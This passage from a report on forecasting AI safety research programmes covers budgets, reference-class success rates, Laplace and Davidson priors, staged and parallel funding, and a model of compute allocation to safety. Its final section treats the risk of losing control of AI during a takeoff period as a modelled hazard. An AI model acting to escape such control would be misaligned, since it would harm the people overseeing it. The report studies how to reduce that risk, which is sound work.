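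The budget also includes no forecast of when anyone will invent trustworthy AI. Juijn and colleagues call trustworthy AI an unsolved scientific problem and accept that any ambitious approach may fail. They propose running three to ten research programmes at once, on approaches such as neurosymbolic AI, provably safe systems and interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network). If ten programmes shared the money equally, each would have about €3 billion, close to the cost of the Large Hadron Collider. If none succeeded, the institute could still rent out its computers, although their value would fall as newer chips came on sale.

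Other proposed budgets for a European institute ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion. In February 2025, the European Commission instead announced a €20 billion fund for several large AI computing centres. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the plan to a CERN for AI, but the centres are meant mainly to give companies and researchers computing power, not to pursue a single research goal.

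### Companies and targets without a full budget

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company intended to make safe superintelligence its first product. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. In November 2025, Sutskever estimated that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. A company that needs 20 years will probably need much more money than one that needs five, so the $3 billion has no clear relation to that estimate.

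Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, co-founded AMI Labs to develop AI that learns how the physical world works and uses that knowledge to plan. LeCun believes such systems would be more reliable and easier to control than language models. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the research could take years to produce commercial applications. AMI Labs' investors are buying a share of possible future profits, so the amount raised reflects the founders' reputations and the size of the market as well as the cost of the work.

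In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to make interpretability reliable enough to detect most problems in AI models by 2027, but he did not publish a budget. The word "most" makes the target vague because nobody has a complete list of the problems. Researchers could test progress by hiding known faults in models and counting how many another team finds, but that would not show how many unknown faults the team would miss.

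### Why the sums differ so much

| Programme | Sum | Date | Where the sum comes from | What it is meant to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | About $40 million | First products in 2027 | Donations | A guardrail for other AI systems |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | End of 2027 | Public agency's budget | Proof tools and demonstrations |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | Several years | Investment | AI that understands the physical world |
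| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion | 5 to 20 years for human-like learning | Investment | Safe superintelligence |
| Dalrymple's 2023 plan | Less than the Large Hadron Collider | Consortium by 2029 | Dalrymple's judgement | A verified AI that prevents catastrophes |
| CERN for AI | €31.5 billion | Three years | Itemised costs | Competitive and trustworthy AI |
| Superalignment | 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power | July 2027 | Company's promise | Methods to control superintelligence |
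| Anthropic's interpretability target | None published | 2027 | – | Detection of most problems in models |

The budget for a CERN for AI is more than 450 times that of Safeguarded AI and roughly 1,000 times LawZero's launch funding. The most obvious reason is that the CERN for AI would buy its own computers, while Safeguarded AI's teams use models that companies have paid to train. But even excluding chips, connections, buildings and energy, the CERN for AI would cost €5.5 billion, about 80 times as much as Safeguarded AI.

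Most of that remaining difference comes from staff size. The institute would employ 3,000 people, while ARIA's £59 million, at the same €500,000 per person per year, would pay for only about 40 people for three and a half years. The institute would need more staff because it would run several research programmes and also build general-purpose models, whereas Safeguarded AI needs only to show that its tools work in a few cases.

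Dalrymple's two plans show the effect of scope most clearly because they rest on the same idea. The maximum cost he gave for a model of the world is more than 40 times the £59 million budget for tools and demonstrations. A funder who hears that provably safe AI costs £59 million, or as much as a particle accelerator, needs to know which plan the figure covers.

Averaging these sums would be meaningless because they include donations, investments, a public budget and the price of a computing centre. None of them is a P50 or P80 estimate of the cost of reaching a stated level of reliability. They can still help a forecaster price parts of a new programme. ARIA's awards suggest about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for a team that builds one verified piece of security software, and Juijn and colleagues' table lists computing equipment prices that the forecaster can update.

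The deadlines need the same caution because many of them depend on when people want the result, and so don't show how long the research will take. Dalrymple's 15 years was the longest wait the players in his game would accept. The 2029 date for his consortium was meant to reassure people who feared a slowdown in AI. OpenAI gave its team four years at a time when it thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

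Amodei's essay includes both the 2027 target and a forecast that interpretability would be able to find a wide range of problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The two goals are very similar, but the target is at least three years earlier. Amodei wanted the earlier date because he feared that very powerful AI would arrive before interpretability was ready.

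## Building a forecast for a problem nobody has solved

Overrun data come mostly from finished projects. They can show how far a nuclear power station usually exceeds its budget, but not whether anyone will find a working formal definition of harm. To estimate the chance that a project will ever succeed, a forecaster needs records that include failed projects.

### Success rates in research

Drug development has some of the best records of this kind. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II whether it seems to work, and Phase III whether it works in a large group of patients. The company then applies for approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023 as 47%, 28%, 55% and 92%. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. Successful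 drugs take an average of 10.5 years from Phase I to approval, according to BIO, an American biotechnology trade association.

The rate changes over time and between classes of drug. Chancellor (2024) traces a widely used benchmark of 10.4% to a 2014 article, and BIO reported 7.9% for 2011 to 2020. Statista's *Probability of success for new rare disease and high prevalence disease drugs* lists rates of 17% for rare diseases and 5.9% for common chronic ones over the same decade. A forecaster who uses the rate for the wrong class can therefore be off by a factor of nearly three.

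A drug in Phase I is further along than most new AI architectures, because chemists can already make it and have tested it in the laboratory. But an AI team can change its design after a bad result, while a drug company can't change a molecule halfway through a trial. These differences make the 6.7% success rate a poor direct estimate for AI, though it does show how often ambitious research fails even when experts have chosen the candidates carefully and have a lot of money at stake.

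A much smaller portfolio comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model attempt all six Millennium Prize problems then open. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that it solved one, at a cost of millions of dollars in computing. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. One success in six attempts is 17%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

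### Multiplying the steps

A programme can be unlikely to succeed even if each of its steps will probably work. If it needs four steps and each has a 70% chance of working, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, and with eight such steps it falls to 6%.

The calculation is right only if each figure is the chance that a step works given that the earlier ones did. The drug figures meet this condition because the Phase III rate counts only drugs that passed Phase II. People who estimate the steps of a research plan often judge each step separately, which can make the result too low. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a team's underlying theory is sound. If it is, each of the four steps independently has a 90% chance of working, and if not, each has a 50% chance. Judged separately, each step has a 70% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 24%. The chance that all four work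 is actually 36%, because success at the first step is evidence that the theory is sound, which makes the later steps more likely to work.

Alternative routes also raise the overall chance of success. If a team has two independent ways to complete a step, each with a 70% chance of working, the step has a 91% chance. Lists of required steps tend to omit such alternatives, which makes the estimate too low. They also tend to omit steps that nobody has thought of, which makes it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

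### Estimating from time already spent

Sometimes all a forecaster knows is that people have worked on a problem for *n* years without solving it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. It assumes that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that before the work began every value from 0 to 100% was equally likely. The chance of success in the next *m* years is then

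*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, a problem that has gone unsolved for 70 years has a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of being solved in the next ten. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record, so the chance is never zero, however long the record of failure.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. The 64 years of failure from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 to 2020 gave a 20% chance of success by 2036. Davidson did not believe this figure, partly because the rule also implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance of success within the first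 ten years to 99%.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution was to replace Laplace's 50% with a more realistic chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, the formula becomes

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Raising *N* to 300 lowers the chance of human-level AI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. *N* is easy to interpret because the formula gives an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years of work.

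To choose *N*, Davidson looked at four reference classes:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 at the very least; 1/300 on a cautious view; 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Important technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or the total number of expected breakthroughs would be implausibly high |
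| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considered the first class the most relevant. Its 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years. He lowered his cautious estimate because the list leaves out fields that failed. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and described all the supporting arguments as fairly weak.

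Far more people work on AI now than in the 1950s, so a year of research today should count for more than a year did then. To account for this, Davidson tried two other units: growth in the total number of years researchers had worked, and growth in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the next 16 years would contain an unusually large number of attempts. The chance by 2036 was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researchers' time and 15% counting computing power. A weighted average of the three, with a 10% chance that such AI is impossible, gave 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave results between 1% and 18%.

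A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide to the method, called the method "useless", arguing that research has no clear first trial that could be given a sensible probability. Davidson replies to such objections that the result depends on the inputs, not on the idea of separate trials. He also tried models in which several steps had to succeed in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

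A greater weakness is that the method deliberately ignores how close researchers are to the goal. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, since the best AI systems were far from human level. If the AI Futures Project's dates are roughly right, the same omission makes them too low five years later. The method gives a starting point for someone with no other evidence, and good evidence about progress should quickly outweigh it.

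Such evidence may not exist for one step in a reliability programme. In an invented example, suppose people have worked seriously on a formal definition of harm for ten years without success, and a forecaster puts the chance of success in the first year at 1/50. The formula then gives a 5/64, or 8%, chance of success in the next five years. With a first-year chance of 1/20, it would give 15%. A team that claims 70% for this step should be able to explain what it knows that the formula leaves out.

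### What happened to the record of mathematical conjectures

Mathematical conjectures are a good test of waiting-time estimates because they have a clear start and finish. For *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an AI Impacts study, Bergal used the group's list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020. Leaving out the unsolved ones would have made the typical wait look too short, so Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats the time a conjecture has been open so far as the minimum for its wait.

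The results closely fitted a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures still open at any time were solved within the next 117 years. An open conjecture therefore had about a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, or 6% over ten years. Bergal warned of several biases. For example, people may remember an old conjecture mainly because somebody solved it, or because it was unusually hard.

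Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). At the start of 2026 it had been open for 166 years, and Bergal's half-life and Laplace's rule both gave it a 0.6% chance of being solved that year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long in the proof language Lean, probably more than all the Lean code people had written before, according to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, after several independent programs had checked the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

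With the Navier–Stokes problem, that made two of the six open Millennium problems solved in one year. If each had an independent 0.6% chance of being solved that year, the probability of two or more solutions was about one in 1,900. The better explanation is that the chances were higher than 0.6% and linked. Bergal's record described how fast people solved problems without much help from AI, and AI then began to help much more on many problems at once. The *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, refers to a "new era of mathematics that has come upon us so suddenly".

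There had been some warning in April, when Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that AI models had solved more than half of the problems in First Proof, a test based on research mathematics. A forecaster who saw this could have given weight to both the old rate and a much faster one. The chance of solving a given problem within five years is 3% at the old rate of 0.6% a year, and 87% at a rate of two problems in six each year. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would say 45%, which mostly reflects uncertainty about which rate applies.

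The faster rate may not apply to the hardest parts of a reliability programme, such as defining harm. Mathematicians had already stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely, and software could check the proof within a day. Researchers trying to define harm have no precise statement of the problem and no software that can quickly check an answer. Even for the Riemann proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute expects the path to human understanding to be "arduous".

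### A forecast for an imaginary programme

Suppose a team asks for $1 billion over five years to build a proof-carrying AI system that controls part of an electricity grid. At most one in 100,000 of the system's actions may be harmful. The table lists every input to the forecast.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and planned duration | $1 billion, 5 years | Assumption |
| A definition of harm passes tests chosen by outsiders | 70% | Assumption |
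| The model of the grid is then accurate enough | 70% | Assumption |
| The verifier then works on a large enough network | 70% | Assumption |
| The whole system then meets its target in a trial | 70% | Assumption |
| Cost uplift if the programme succeeds | 67% at P50, 202% at P80 | Sourced from Budzier and colleagues; applying it to AI is an assumption |
| Schedule uplift if the programme succeeds | 40% at P50, 104% at P80 | Sourced from Budzier and colleagues; applying it to AI is an assumption |
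| Cost if the programme fails | $1 billion | Assumption |

The chance of success is 24%. If the programme succeeds, it costs $1.67 billion at P50 and $3.02 billion at P80, and takes 7 years at P50 and 10.2 years at P80. The chance of a finished system within 7 years is therefore half of 24%, or 12%, and the chance within 10.2 years is 80% of 24%, or about 19%. If failures are included, the duration has no P50, because 76% of such programmes never finish.

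The overall cost looks much safer than it should because 76% of the outcomes are failures, which cost exactly $1 billion each. Adding the cheapest fifth of the successes brings the share of outcomes that cost $1.15 billion or less to 81%. A funder who asked only for the P80 cost would get a figure just under $1.15 billion and might take it as a sign of good management. The past AI programmes that kept to their budgets but missed their goals looked safe in the same way.

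The assumption about failures is optimistic because it requires the funder to know, when the first $1 billion runs out, which programmes deserve more money. A funder who can't tell will sometimes spend $2 billion or $3 billion on a failure.

#### Changing the class

The four 70% figures are an inside view. The next table replaces their product with two success rates from past research and leaves the other inputs unchanged. None of the five AI programmes described earlier reached its main goal, so their success rate is zero out of five, which becomes one out of seven after adding Laplace's imaginary success and failure. The last column adds the cost of the expected failures to the $1.67 billion cost of the success.

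| Source of the success rate | Chance of success | Finished within 7 years | Finished within 10.2 years | Spending per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 70% (assumption) | 24% | 12% | 19% | $4.8 billion |
| Five past AI programmes (sourced record, adjusted by Laplace's rule) | 14% | 7% | 11% | $7.7 billion |
| New drugs from Phase I (sourced) | 6.7% | 3% | 5% | $15.6 billion |

The cost of a success also depends on the reference class. The UK government's IT projects had a median overrun of zero, which would leave the P50 at $1 billion. Research-stage estimates for the chemical plants RAND studied averaged 49% of the final cost, which suggests about $2 billion. The most ambitious weapons of the 1950s suggest $3.4 billion to $5 billion. The last two results are based on averages, so they are not directly comparable with a P50.

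The 14% is probably the best starting point of the three. It comes from only five programmes, but they attempted the same kind of work, while the 70% figures come from people who are seeking the funding. The team could justify a higher figure with results. If outsiders had already tested its definition of harm and found that it worked, only three steps would remain, and the chance of all three succeeding would be 34%. Better AI could also help with particular steps. If it raised the verifier's chance of success from 70% to 95% and changed nothing else, the whole programme's chance would rise from 24% to 33%.

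### Paying in stages

A funder facing a 14% or 24% chance of success doesn't have to choose between paying $1 billion and paying nothing. Suppose the four steps cost $100 million, $200 million, $300 million and $400 million, with no overruns, and the funder pays for each one only if the previous one worked. The expected spending, in millions of dollars, is

100 + 0.7 × 200 + 0.49 × 300 + 0.343 × 400 = 524

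The chance of success is still 24%, but spending per success falls from $4.2 billion to $2.2 billion. Expected spending would rise to $742 million if the most expensive step came first and the cheapest last. When the steps can go in any order, a funder should begin with those that are cheap and likely to fail.

Each stage also needs a test that a bad design would fail. Suppose the team builds a small prototype before the first stage. A design that will eventually work has a 90% chance of passing the prototype test, and one that won't has a 30% chance. A pass raises the chance of success from 24% to 49%, and a failure lowers it to 4%. If the team chooses easy examples, so that 80% of unworkable designs pass too, a pass raises the chance only to 26%. The Georgetown translation demonstration was this weaker kind of test.

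The funder can also decide in advance when to stop. Suppose a working system is worth $2.5 billion. The programme is worth starting, because a 24% chance of $2.5 billion is worth $600 million and the expected spending is $524 million. Once the first three steps have succeeded, the last has a 70% chance of delivering $2.5 billion, so it is worth paying for if it costs less than $1.75 billion. The $600 million already spent does not affect this limit. Writing the limit down at the start makes it harder for a team to argue later that the funder has come too far to stop. A funder can stop when circumstances change, as ARIA did when it cancelled its £18 million award before any team received it.

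### Parallel teams

When nobody knows which approach will work, a funder can pay for several at once. The economist Richard Nelson studied this strategy for RAND and published a formal model of it in 1961. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) writes that it suits projects that attempt a large advance, where the best approach is very uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. He thought it might sometimes even make sense to develop several complete systems and choose between them after testing. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes a more economical version in which the approaches run side by side only until one is clearly the best.

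Finding a definition of harm meets Nelson's conditions well, because the work is uncertain and needs researchers more than equipment. Suppose one team has a 30% chance of finding a definition. Five independent teams would have an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. But the teams may all fail for the same reason. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that no definition exists, and that each team has a 50% chance of finding one if it does. A single team's chance is still 30%, but five teams together reach only 58%, and adding more teams of the same kind could never raise that above 60%. A funder gets more from teams with different ideas than from five teams with similar training and the same favourite method.

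Parallel work mainly saves time. In the staged programme, adding a second team to the first step would raise that step's chance of success from 70% to 91% and the programme's from 24% to 31%. Spending per success stays at $2.2 billion if the second team starts only after the first has failed, but the programme may take a year or two longer. Starting both teams together avoids that delay and raises spending per success to $2.4 billion. Whether the time saved is worth the extra 10% depends on the losses a delay would cause. Nelson warned that his model was too crude to give reliable numbers, and the same is true of this example.

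### How much computing power should go to safety?

An AI company has to make a similar decision about its computers, because it can't use a chip for safety research and for something else at the same time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models one company during a "takeoff period". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a follow-up paper, defines this as the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

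At full speed, the company spends 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers, and the period lasts 18 months. The model adds up the danger of losing control of AI over the whole period. If the total is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − *e*^(−*H*)

At full speed this probability is 75%. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. In the model, eight months of safety work at the usual 5% halves that danger.

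Gan then lets a regulator move computing power from customers to safety, up to a limit of 11.5% of the value customers would have received during the period. Giving safety a constant 14.8% of computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of that computing power early lowers the probability to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. Under this policy, safety starts with more than a third of the computing power and falls to 5% about halfway to the most capable AI. If the original probability is 25% instead, the same policy lowers it to 14%. In both cases *H* falls by about half, so the reduction in percentage points depends mostly on the forecaster's initial estimate of the danger.

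Whether the company should take the extra computing power only from customers depends on what share of its computing power they could use once capability research ends. Above 63.5%, doing so is cheaper. Below that, the company should slow its capability research as well. The answer changes if the company uses more than 64% of its computing power for capability research, because a small cut then causes little delay. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, which favours slowing research. However, that share also includes free users, internal work and some safety research.

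Gan describes the results as conditional on judgments about risk, not as estimates. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which judged that a safer approach would lower it to 40%. Gan treats that approach as a 12-month pause at the start and uses the judgment to set how well safety research works. The main version also assumes that half of the usual learning would continue even with no computing power set aside for safety, that knowledge from weaker models remains just as useful for stronger ones, and that the danger ends with the takeoff period. When safety research also makes models more capable, a policy chosen in advance can be several percentage points worse than one chosen with full information.

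Gan's model assumes that safety knowledge grows steadily for as long as the company pays for it, as it might when researchers reduce failures they can already measure. The advice to spend early therefore suits that work better than the search for a definition of harm, which could use a third of a company's computing power and produce nothing. It makes sense to fund that search in stages, starting small and adding computing power when a definition passes its first test.
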